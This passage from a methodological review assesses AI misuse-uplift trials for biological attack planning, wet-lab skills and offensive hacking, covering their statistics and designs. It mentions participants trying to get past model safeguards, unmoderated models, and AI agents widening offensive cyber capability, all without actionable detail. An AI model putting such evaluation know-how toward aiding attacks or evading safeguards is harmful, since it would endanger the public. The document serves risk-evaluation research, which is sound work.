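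A precise estimate of uplift requires a large trial. If 5 of 100 people succeed in each arm, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the uplift runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points. The AI could still have more than doubled the success rate, from 5 to 11 per cent. With 1,000 people in each arm and the same success rates, the interval would run from about −2 to +2.

An average can also hide large gains for a few people. Paskov and colleagues note that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour rather than average effects. If the AI raised the chance of success by 50 percentage points for four people in every hundred and did nothing for the rest, the average uplift would be only two points. If the success rate without the AI were 5 per cent, even a trial with 1,000 people per arm would miss an effect of that size about half the time.

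A null result under ordinary, present-day conditions supports only the conclusion that people like the participants, with their current skills, gain little from the current model. That is useful to a developer worried about casual misuse in the next few months, but it is not evidence about trained teams or about the same people after long practice.

A positive result under ideal conditions shows that the AI *can* help with the task, but a real attacker may have less time, poorer equipment or a model that refuses. The same result is more worrying under ordinary conditions because people are already benefiting without special help, though it remains uncertain whether a gain on a surrogate outcome would lead to real harm.

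Paskov and colleagues warn that weak or poorly reported studies can lead to false confidence or to unnecessarily burdensome rules. Trials under ordinary conditions are more likely to lead to false confidence, and trials under ideal conditions to unnecessary rules. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing a dangerous model would be 20 times as bad as restricting a harmless one. It should restrict a model whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 20), or about 5 per cent. If it thinks releasing the dangerous model would be only three times as bad, perhaps because restrictions would slow medical research, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. A regulator with the 5 per cent threshold could reasonably act on a positive result under ideal conditions without knowing how large the effect is in the real world.

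The choice of statistical threshold involves the same trade-off. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05, to reduce false positives. If an AI raises the success rate from 5 to 15 per cent, a trial with 140 people in each arm would fail to detect the effect about 20 per cent of the time at the usual threshold and about half the time at the stricter one. The stricter threshold makes sense for a company's claim that its product raises productivity, but in a misuse trial it increases the chance of overlooking a real danger. The paper also suggests equivalence testing for hypotheses of little or no effect. This method tests whether an effect is smaller than a limit chosen in advance, as a claim of safety requires.

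*Measuring skill-based uplift* argues that regulators and designers do not currently face a go/no-go decision that needs one unambiguous answer, so researchers should take several measurements and record how people use the AI. Such records would help explain any result. But developers do face yes-or-no decisions, as Anthropic did when it decided whether to put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

### Do ideal conditions give an upper bound?

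The case for testing under ideal conditions depends on the assumption that the AI's effect is largest under those conditions. On that assumption, if well-supported people gain nothing from the AI, an ordinary attacker will gain nothing either.

Medical evidence gives this some support. In *Influence of Pragmatic Designs on Estimation of Clinical Effects among Randomized Trials*, Weisenfeld and Travison (2025) compared 171 explanatory trials with 200 pragmatic ones. They divided the effect each trial found by the effect its investigators had assumed when planning it. The median ratio was 0.60 for the explanatory trials and 0.44 for the pragmatic ones. One likely reason, according to Singer and Vincent, is that explanatory designs are meant to maximize the effect, while the variety of patients in pragmatic trials can dilute it.

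However, the two groups overlapped heavily. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.07 to 1.07 in the explanatory trials and from 0.06 to 0.89 in the pragmatic ones. Few of the pragmatic trials had followed an efficacy trial of the same treatment, so the comparison is mostly between different treatments. *Meta-research on pragmatism of randomized trials* describes a database for studying how pragmatism influences estimated effects, and treats that influence as still undetermined. Even if ideal conditions tend to produce larger effects, the effects measured under them are not necessarily an upper bound.

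The assumption can fail because uplift is a difference between two groups, and better conditions may help both:

change in uplift = rise in the AI arm's success rate − rise in the control arm's success rate

Better conditions increase the uplift only if they help the AI arm more than the control arm. A similar problem arises in smoking cessation trials. According to *Variability and effectiveness of comparator group interventions in smoking cessation trials*, the effect observed in a trial depends on the support given to the control group as well as on the treatment. *Estimating the true effectiveness of smoking cessation interventions under variable comparator conditions* adds that trial reports often describe that support poorly. The protocol of the Dutch HIV trial cites research in which the quality of usual care explained about 34 percentage points of the difference in success rates between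 control groups.

Researchers could, for example, run an uplift trial twice, once without coaching and once with an expert who coaches both arms on the task.

| | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without coaching | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3 |
| With coaching | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 1.2 |

Coaching raises the success rate by 45 percentage points in both arms, so the difference between them stays at ten points. But the risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, falls from 3 to 1.2. A reader could conclude from the first trial that AI triples the chance of success, and from the second that AI raises it by only a fifth.

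The choice of measure affects the success rate predicted for real attackers. Suppose 1 per cent of them would succeed without AI. Adding ten percentage points gives a success rate of 11 per cent with AI, whereas multiplying by 3 gives 3 per cent and multiplying by 1.2 gives 1.2 per cent. The two trials don't show which prediction is right.

Coaching can also shrink the measured uplift, because the coach and the AI may catch the same mistakes. If coached participants succeeded 50 per cent of the time without AI and 52 per cent with it, the measured uplift would be two percentage points, even if uncoached novices would have gained ten. The trial would then understate the benefit to people who have no expert to ask.

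The relevant comparison depends on the threat model. A team with its own expert would have that person's help with or without AI, so the coached trial fits it better. The uncoached trial is a better fit for a lone novice, who has no coach in either case. Comparing coached people who have AI with uncoached people who don't would show an uplift of 55 points, but most of that would come from the coaching.

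Training in how to use AI, unlike coaching on the task, is of no use to people without AI. Researchers can therefore reasonably give it to the AI arm alone, provided it contains no hints about the task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cautions that training can introduce confounding variables.

Uplift cannot exceed the AI arm's success rate, because the control arm's rate cannot fall below zero. This makes the AI arm's rate a firmer upper bound than the difference between the arms. If only 2 per cent of well-supported people with an unrestricted model succeed, attackers in worse conditions cannot gain more than about 2 percentage points, allowing for sampling error. In the coached trial above, the same reasoning gives a limit of 60 points, which is too high to be reassuring.

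Even this limit applies only if the participants' conditions are at least as good as the attacker's in every respect that affects success. If a trial provides expert coaching and a model without safeguards but lasts only two days, an attacker with six months could still do better than the participants.

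## The first planning trials: RAND, OpenAI and Meta

The first well-known trials of misuse uplift date from 2023 and 2024. RAND and OpenAI tested whether AI helped people plan biological attacks, and Meta tested whether it helped them break into practice computers. None of the three trials found a statistically significant uplift in its chosen statistical analysis. The models tested are now several generations old, so the results have little bearing on current AI.

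Researchers have since run trials that are larger or closer to the real task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) put novices in a working laboratory for eight weeks. Amazon's planning study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), had 527 red teams, compared with 15 in RAND's.

### RAND: teams with guarded models

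For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of researchers to play malicious groups planning an attack. The four scenarios involved a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilize a region and a private military company. Three teams, called red cells, worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, while the other two each also had one of two unnamed AI models from summer 2023, with safeguards on.

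Each cell had three members, ideally a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of AI. They had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored each plan, discussed it and then scored it again. RAND combined the biological and operational scores into one measure of viability:

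viability = √(biological score × operational score)

This formula penalizes lopsided plans. A plan that scored 1 for biology and 9 for operations would get 3, not the ordinary average of 5.

The cells with AI averaged 3.30 and the internet-only cells 3.52, a difference of −0.22 (p = 0.64). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64 per cent of the time. The scores of the individual cells give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8, so AI could have raised the average by most of a point without the trial detecting it. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they would need ten times as many cells to detect a difference of 0.22. The spread of their scores suggests that they would need about 17 times as many for even an observed gap of exactly that size to reach significance.

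Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what these models could help with. The scores are too imprecise to establish this, but the chat logs support it because they contained no critical information that gave the AI cells a meaningful advantage. No cell produced a plan that the experts considered satisfactory, but only 11 cells had AI, and no successes in 11 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 24 per cent.

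Those 11 include three extra cells that worked on the third scenario. Two "crimson" cells, whose members had operational experience but knew little about biology or AI, came last and third from last of the 15. A "black" cell of skilled AI users with no background in biology or operations came first, with 5.24. Judging from its logs, it seems to have done well by reading scientific papers, not by using the AI. Its score is probably too high, because only four experts graded it, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. RAND had no internet-only cells with the same backgrounds, so these results can't show how much AI helps such people, but they do suggest that the choice of team members mattered more than access to AI.

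Refusals also affected the result. One model refused to answer so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The other gave more information, but in small pieces that needed checking.

### OpenAI: individuals and a model without refusals

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. All participants could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well. The experts who received GPT-4 used a research-only version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the standard version with its safeguards.

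All participants worked alone on five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody would learn a complete method. Participants had up to five hours under supervision, and the median participant in each group took a little over three. Graders then scored the answers on 10-point scales without knowing which came from people with AI.

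With GPT-4, the experts' mean accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI cautioned that the gain in completeness might partly reflect how people recorded their answers, because AI models write at length while people who search the web don't always record every detail they find. OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time.

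The experts gained more than the students, but the trial can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of removing refusals, because the experts also had the less restricted model. A simple text search found refusals in about 10 per cent of the students' conversations and 1 per cent of the experts', and OpenAI noticed students spending time trying to get round the safeguards.

### The dispute over significance

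OpenAI ran a separate test for each of five measures, on each of five tasks, in each of two groups. That makes 50 tests, and two or three of them would probably fall below the usual threshold of p < 0.05 even if GPT-4 had no effect. To guard against this, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Applied to all 50, it gives

0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001

None of the differences passed the corrected threshold. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

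Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that this single test was the obvious one to run. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated comparisons with no clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had set out to learn whether AI makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had, probably by accident, understated a result that should worry people.

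Marcus is right that the correction made the trial much less sensitive. With 25 people per arm, a one-sided test at 0.05 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. At 0.001, the effect has to be more than 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. But his argument would be stronger if OpenAI had chosen total accuracy as its main measure before seeing the data, and OpenAI listed five measures without singling one out. If OpenAI had named total accuracy in advance and tested it once in each group, the corrected threshold would have been 0.025.

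Some of his other arguments are weaker. Marcus notes that more experts reached a high score with GPT-4 than without it on each of the five tasks, and compares this to flipping five tails in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 32. The comparison assumes that the tasks were independent, but the same 50 people did all five, so a slightly stronger group could have come out ahead on every one. He also notes that on one task, four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the high score, compared with one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference and five of the 50 would have succeeded anyway, at least four of them would land in the GPT-4 group about one time in six.

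OpenAI does not appear to have replied to Marcus directly, but it had already made part of his point by warning that standard statistical methods aim to avoid false positives, while in risk assessment a false negative may do far more harm. It also interpreted its results as a sign that the research-only model may help experts find information about biological threats. Some readers drew a simpler conclusion, as in a forum post titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, whose author later added a note about Marcus's criticism.

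### Meta: practice hacking with Llama 3

In Meta's exercise, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), participants carried out attacks rather than planning them. Sixty-two Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security, tried to take control of practice computers on a commercial hacking site. They spent an hour on one computer with a search engine, then an hour on another with a search engine and an unmoderated version of Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. The researchers counted how many of four phases each person completed, from scanning the network to gaining full control.

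The novices completed 32 of a possible 124 phases without the AI and 39 with it, an increase of 22 per cent (p = 0.34). The experts completed 6 per cent fewer with it (p = 0.75). No novice finished all four phases on either computer.

Wan and colleagues randomized which computer each person attacked first, but everyone worked without AI in the first hour and with it in the second, so this was not a randomized comparison of people with and without AI. Participants may have done better in the second hour because of what they had learned in the first, or worse because they were tired or late for a meeting. One participant hesitated to interrupt the AI's long answers because the researchers were watching. Since some of these influences would improve performance with AI and others would worsen it, nobody can tell whether the exercise overstated or understated the AI's effect.

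Wan and colleagues called the uplift negligible in their main discussion, but conceded in an appendix that they could not tell whether AI, chance or bias caused the differences. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, refers to "insignificant uplift", which a reader could easily take to mean a small effect. Participants' impressions were also a poor guide to the AI's effect. Twenty-two of the 31 novices thought they had learned faster with the AI, but participants' ratings of it had almost no correlation with how much their times improved.

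### Scores on PRECIS-2

The scores below depend on a reference user for each trial. RAND's is a small group with some knowledge of biology and AI, using a public model from 2023. The table covers only the expert group in OpenAI's trial, and the reference user there is a biologist working alone with the public version of GPT-4. Meta's is a technically capable person without security expertise who has downloaded Llama 3. "Better" and "worse" compare the participants' conditions with the reference user's.

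| Item | RAND | OpenAI (experts) | Meta (novices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 3: relevant research experience, but no attacker's motives | 4: the right qualifications, but no attacker's motives | 3: technical staff of one company |
| Recruitment | 1: researchers joined an organized exercise | 1: paid participants who passed background checks | 1: advertisements to employees |
| Setting | 3, worse: secured network, no print or dark-web sources | 1, worse: guarded site, no phones | 3, better: ready-made attack machine |
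| Organisation | 4, better: short guide to using AI | 2, better: training and expert facilitators | 3, better: supervisors on a video call |
| Flexibility of delivery | 4, worse: ordinary safeguards, but one fixed model | 1, mostly better: no refusals, but no web browsing | 3, worse: no safeguards, as for any downloader, but only a chat window |
| Flexibility of adherence | 5: teams could ignore the AI | 5: use was optional | 4: encouragement, but no rules on how much to use it |
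| Follow-up | 3, worse: seven weeks, with chats logged | 1, worse: five hours under observation | 1, worse: one hour with the AI |
| Primary outcome | 1: graded plan | 1: graded answers to separate tasks | 3: real intrusion into a practice machine |
| Primary analysis | 5: all 12 red cells as assigned | 5: everyone as assigned, whether or not they used the AI | 2: only people who completed both hours |
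| Comparator | 3, worse: internet without any AI | 3, worse: internet without any AI | 3, worse: internet without AI, always first |

The RAND and OpenAI trials differ most in flexibility of delivery, because RAND kept the safeguards on and OpenAI removed them for the experts. RAND tested what a group could get from a model as companies then offered it, which is useful when deciding whether to release a model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI's expert group tested what GPT-4 could contribute if its safeguards failed, which helps a developer decide how strong the safeguards need to be.

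A trial with three arms could answer both questions, like the three-arm version of the radiotherapy trial. Suppose participants average 4.0 points with the internet alone, 5.0 with an unrestricted model and 4.2 with the same model under safeguards. Then

uplift with safeguards = uplift without safeguards − reduction due to safeguards

or 0.2 = 1.0 − 0.8. A trial with only the guarded model would find almost nothing, and its investigators could not tell whether the model lacked useful knowledge or the refusals had kept users from getting it. Subtracting RAND's result from OpenAI's can't fill this gap. OpenAI noted that the two trials also differed in their tasks, scoring, sample size and duration, and that RAND studied teams.

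Removing the safeguards lowered OpenAI's delivery score to 1 but did not lower Meta's, because anyone who downloads Llama 3 can run it without moderation. OpenAI's score would rise to about 4 if the trial were judged against an attacker who had already got past GPT-4's safeguards.

### Newer cyber trials

Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial that UK AISI commissioned from RAND between September 2025 and January 2026. They avoided the main flaw in Meta's design by randomizing access to AI. They too found no statistically significant uplift. Participants struggled even with AI, and almost none succeeded at the harder challenges.

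The RAND team then compared human performance with that of AI agents, which carry out a series of actions themselves instead of only advising a person. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the AI of April 2026 made offensive capabilities much more widely available than the 2025 models had, even to people with no special expertise. The earlier null result was therefore outdated within months.

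A later trial with skilled people found a large effect. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They matched 40 participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair a coding agent that could run commands on its own. The other member could not use any AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network.

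Participants with the agent averaged 65.95 points for the weaknesses they found, compared with 26.75 for those without it, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 with AI got into the internal part of the network, compared with three of the 20 without. The uplift was 50 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 24 to 76, ignoring the pairing. The best individual score, 158, came from someone without AI.

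Better models alone can't explain the contrast with Meta's result. Yu and colleagues gave participants eight hours instead of one, and an agent instead of a chatbot whose suggestions they had to copy by hand. They also tested only one network and one model. Their participants already had relevant experience, so the trial is closer to a skilled attacker's situation than a novice's.

Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once with no human involved. It scored 76, above the average for people who had its help, but never reached the internal network. Human involvement therefore added nothing to the total score on average but seemed to matter a great deal for the depth of intrusion, although a single run is weak evidence for either conclusion.

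## Laboratory trials with novices: Los Alamos and Active Site

The planning trials by RAND and OpenAI graded what people wrote. But making a biological agent also takes tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Two studies have tested whether AI helps beginners in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials.

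### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues, describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a common procedure that takes about three days. The researchers randomly assigned five to use the internet and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and the other five to use only the internet. All ten received the necessary equipment and materials, worked separately and could try twice.

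On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three. A laboratory test then found the intended protein in samples from three people with o1 and two without, so the arms differed by one person under the study's definition of success. If o1 made no difference and the same five people would have succeeded in either arm, chance would put at least three of them in the o1 arm half the time.

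Experts also helped participants who got stuck, for example by helping them word another prompt, so that everyone would get as far as possible. Like the coaching in the imaginary trial described earlier, this help may have narrowed the gap between the arms.

The pilot was more informative about errors. In an early version, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, a problem that success rates alone would not have revealed. Switching to o1 seemed to solve it, although people then complained that the model's long answers slowed them down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, points out that confident mistakes like this can waste hours in a laboratory and make unsafe improvisation more likely.

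### Explaining uplift or testing for it

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and laboratory studies will usually be too small. They prefer to divide a task into segments, let people attempt each one even if they failed the one before, and record the number and type of mistakes. They also want to give observations of how people use the AI as much weight as success rates. This is explanatory research in the sense that it investigates how an effect arises.

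A developer who learns from this approach where an AI model helps a novice could write inexpensive automated tests of whether later models help at the same point. The developer could also train a model to refuse to give specific instructions for operating certain equipment.

But observation can't replace a comparison. Watching five people use o1 can reveal that it gives bad advice about equipment, but not whether people with only a search engine lose just as much time to bad web pages. Small studies also miss rare successes. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that the size of the AI arm should be roughly the inverse of the probability that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that probability is 1 per cent, they would want at least 100 people, so as to detect uplift that occurs about 1 per cent of the time. The chance of seeing even one such success among 100 people is

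1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. Raising the chance to 95 per cent would take about 300 people, and one success would still not show that the AI had caused it.

Another of their recommendations is explanatory in the other sense, where investigators choose conditions that make an effect easy to see. Too many people in the pilot succeeded without AI, so the researchers suggest making future tasks harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples, which participants in the control arm might struggle to diagnose. But choosing obstacles because people without AI can't overcome them builds some of the uplift into the design, so the obstacles should come from the threat model instead.

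### The design of Active Site's trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, reports the results. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

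The five tasks represented parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three were "core" tasks: growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus that does not cause disease. The others were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA. For safety, the researchers designed the tasks so that their products did not fit together. The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks.

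Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a suitable method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. Staff taught them laboratory safety but gave no technical help. Before randomization, everyone had four hours of general training in using AI, with no examples from the study.

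People in the AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI and switch between them. They got new models as the companies released them, including GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. The researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines for the internet arm. Four people in that arm later admitted to using AI at least once, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

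Neither arm could send messages or post questions on forums, and participants could not study the tasks outside the sessions. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the two arms' together, so the assessors did not know which came from the AI arm.

### The main result

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A one-sided test of whether the AI arm did better gave a P value of 0.759. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the uplift ran from about −10 to +7 percentage points.

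Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

Active Site explains that the chance of completing all three core tasks is the product of the chances for each, so one or two lucky people can change the result. Two more successes would have put the AI arm ahead. But multiplying the chances is valid only if success at one task is unrelated to success at another. Multiplying gives about 1 per cent for the internet arm (0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12) and 2 per cent for the AI arm, and the real figures were several times higher. Virus production required success at cell culture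 first, and some people were probably better at everything. The primary outcome therefore depended on a few able people and on which arm they happened to join.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in people's skill. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the model's assumptions, there was a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio lay between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval), and about an 86 per cent probability that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the primary test.

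The upper limit makes a very large effect unlikely but still allows a substantial one. For the three core tasks together, the model's interval reached 2.35 times the internet arm's 6.6 per cent, or about 15 per cent.

People with AI also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm reached the step. For each task, the estimated probability that AI helped people progress was between 81 and 96 per cent. However, the results for the steps depend on one another, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Some steps were also very modest, such as reporting that one had started. The pattern suggests that AI makes it easier to begin unfamiliar work. It also suggests that more people with AI might have finished if they had been given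 longer, but the trial ended too soon to tell.

### Cell culture and full attendance

The clearest difference was in cell culture. In the intention-to-treat analysis, which included everyone assigned, 53 of 77 people with AI succeeded (68.8 per cent), compared with 42 of 76 without it (55.3 per cent; P = 0.059). In the per-protocol analysis, which Hong and colleagues limited to the 128 people who had attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 people with AI succeeded (79.7 per cent), compared with 40 of 64 without it (62.5 per cent; P = 0.025).

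The second result is statistically significant at the usual threshold and the first is not, but they hardly differ in substance. The second analysis leaves out 13 people with AI and 12 without. Only two of those excluded from each arm had succeeded, so leaving them out raises the success rate in both arms. The uplift grows from about 14 to 17 percentage points, while the risk ratio moves only from 1.25 to 1.28. This is little evidence that AI works much better for people who attend regularly.

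The researchers had planned separate tests for four tasks and did not correct for multiple comparisons, because they considered each task a distinct skill. Neither result would be significant after a Bonferroni correction, which would lower the threshold to 0.0125. The researchers nevertheless state in their discussion that AI improved performance in cell culture. The finding that people with AI succeeded about six days sooner (P = 0.02) partly supports this claim, but the success rates alone don't establish it.

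### Low success rates and failed forecasts

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8 per cent of people without AI and 40.4 per cent of people with it would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each arm, they would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference. For people without AI, they predicted the success rate in cell culture almost exactly, at 53 per cent. But they expected 58.5 per cent to succeed at cloning and 42 per cent at virus production, and only 18 and 12 per cent did.

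The small number of successes made the trial much less sensitive. At the internet arm's actual success rate of 6.6 per cent, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, meaning a doubling of the odds of success (the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail). That would have raised the success rate to about 12 per cent. Even for an odds ratio of 3, which would have raised it to about 17 per cent, the chance was 73 per cent.

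The researchers relaxed some of the rules as they learned how hard the tasks were. From the second day, they let people move on from the warm-up with less accurate measurements. After the trial, they cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth, because the small quantities of material supplied had limited what even their own staff could produce. They did this before learning who was in which arm, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either one.

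Outside experts were no better at predicting the results. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table shows their median forecasts for the core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
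|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, mostly because they overestimated what novices could do with or without AI. The comparison between groups is uncertain because it included only 17 virologists.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause a trillion dollars in damage. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, their median estimate was 0.7 per cent. They evidently saw laboratory skill as one obstacle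 among several, since a fivefold gain in the trial only roughly doubled their estimate.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in a 2026 essay for the AI evaluation organization METR that the trial was valuable partly because it settled a disagreement about how well novices do without AI. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some leading biology benchmarks.

### Why AI did not help more

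People in the AI arm did use the tool, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. Between the second and eighth weeks, they came to think it had helped them less than they first believed, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to show than to describe.

Some participants may have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI arm never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined pictures of cells or equipment. Neither heavier users nor people who uploaded more images were clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture. People who are struggling may ask more questions, so this doesn't show that using AI more is useless.

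The models also made mistakes. People with AI asked for their first cloning materials sooner than people without it, but were no quicker to ask for the right ones. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a supplied set and a method of joining them. This step needed no manual skill, so it should have suited AI.

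Bad plans caused many of the failures in the AI arm that had looked like poor manual technique. According to the original records, 56 people in that arm had requested the correct fragments, and only 12 of them completed the cloning task, a success rate of 21 per cent for the hands-on part. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong fragments and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people whose final attempt could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41 per cent.

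If all 60 people who requested materials had begun with a workable plan and 41 per cent had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right plan despite bad advice may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The 41 per cent figure also covers only people with AI, so it doesn't explain why the internet arm did equally well at cloning.

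Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make the important mistakes the team found, and think a new trial could show more uplift. The forecasts made after the 2025 results now look low. The forecasters had expected little change, and their median forecast for the AI arm was 7 per cent if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent if it did so in 2030.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn against relying on novices' lack of skill for protection. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision or within weeks on their own, but need years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. Active Site's results are consistent with the estimate for basic techniques, since more than half of the internet arm learned to grow human cells in eight weeks without a teacher.

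The reanalysis also bears on the choice Romero-Severson and colleagues posed between explaining uplift and testing for it, because a large trial can do both if its organizers plan for it. Active Site ran a conventional test of whether uplift occurred, but kept records detailed enough for other researchers to investigate why so many people failed.

### Scores on PRECIS-2

The reference user for these scores has no laboratory training and works alone, using the leading public models of 2025 with their usual safeguards. As before, "better" and "worse" describe the participants' conditions relative to that user's.

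| Item | Los Alamos | Active Site |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 3: no wet-lab experience, but staff of a national laboratory | 4: little wet-lab experience, but no attacker's motives |
| Recruitment | 1: volunteers from one employer | 1: advertisements, hourly pay and a completion bonus |
| Setting | 1, better: working laboratory | 1, better: fully equipped laboratory |
| Organisation | 1, better: all materials and expert help | 2, better: materials and AI training, but no technical help |
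| Flexibility of delivery | 2, worse: one model, chosen by the researchers | 3, better: many models, no safety classifiers |
| Flexibility of adherence | 4: encouragement to use one feature | 4, worse: free use in sessions, none outside them |
| Follow-up | 1, worse: about three days per attempt, under observation | 2, worse: eight weeks, with computer use logged |
| Primary outcome | 2: one routine procedure | 3: real laboratory work, but in separate harmless tasks |
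| Primary analysis | 5: all ten people as assigned | 5: all 153 as assigned, with dropouts counted as failures |
| Comparator | 3, worse: internet without AI | 2, worse: internet without AI or advice from other people |

Active Site's trial was most pragmatic in letting participants plan their own time, choose their own methods and use whichever models they liked, or none. Its most explanatory features were the laboratory, the payments and the restrictions on outside help. The delivery score would rise to 4 if the reference user had a model without safeguards.

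It is debatable how pragmatic the trial was on eligibility. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied biological sciences. The 127 who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with 100 for the general population. The participants may therefore have been more capable than a typical novice, though perhaps not more capable than one who would attempt such a project.

Active Site supplied the laboratory and every material to both arms, so these better conditions did not necessarily favour the AI arm. An attacker would have to obtain all of this, and AI might help with that too, but the trial could not measure any such uplift. The ban on asking other people for advice probably increased the measured uplift. Someone without AI has more need of advice from a knowledgeable stranger on a forum, so allowing such contact might have helped the internet arm more.

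The rule against studying outside the sessions is harder to assess. It controlled the two arms' access to information, but a determined person outside the trial would read in the evenings and could question an AI model for as long as they liked. Participants had a total of 156 hours, roughly a month of full-time work.

### Worst-case risk and the choice of novices

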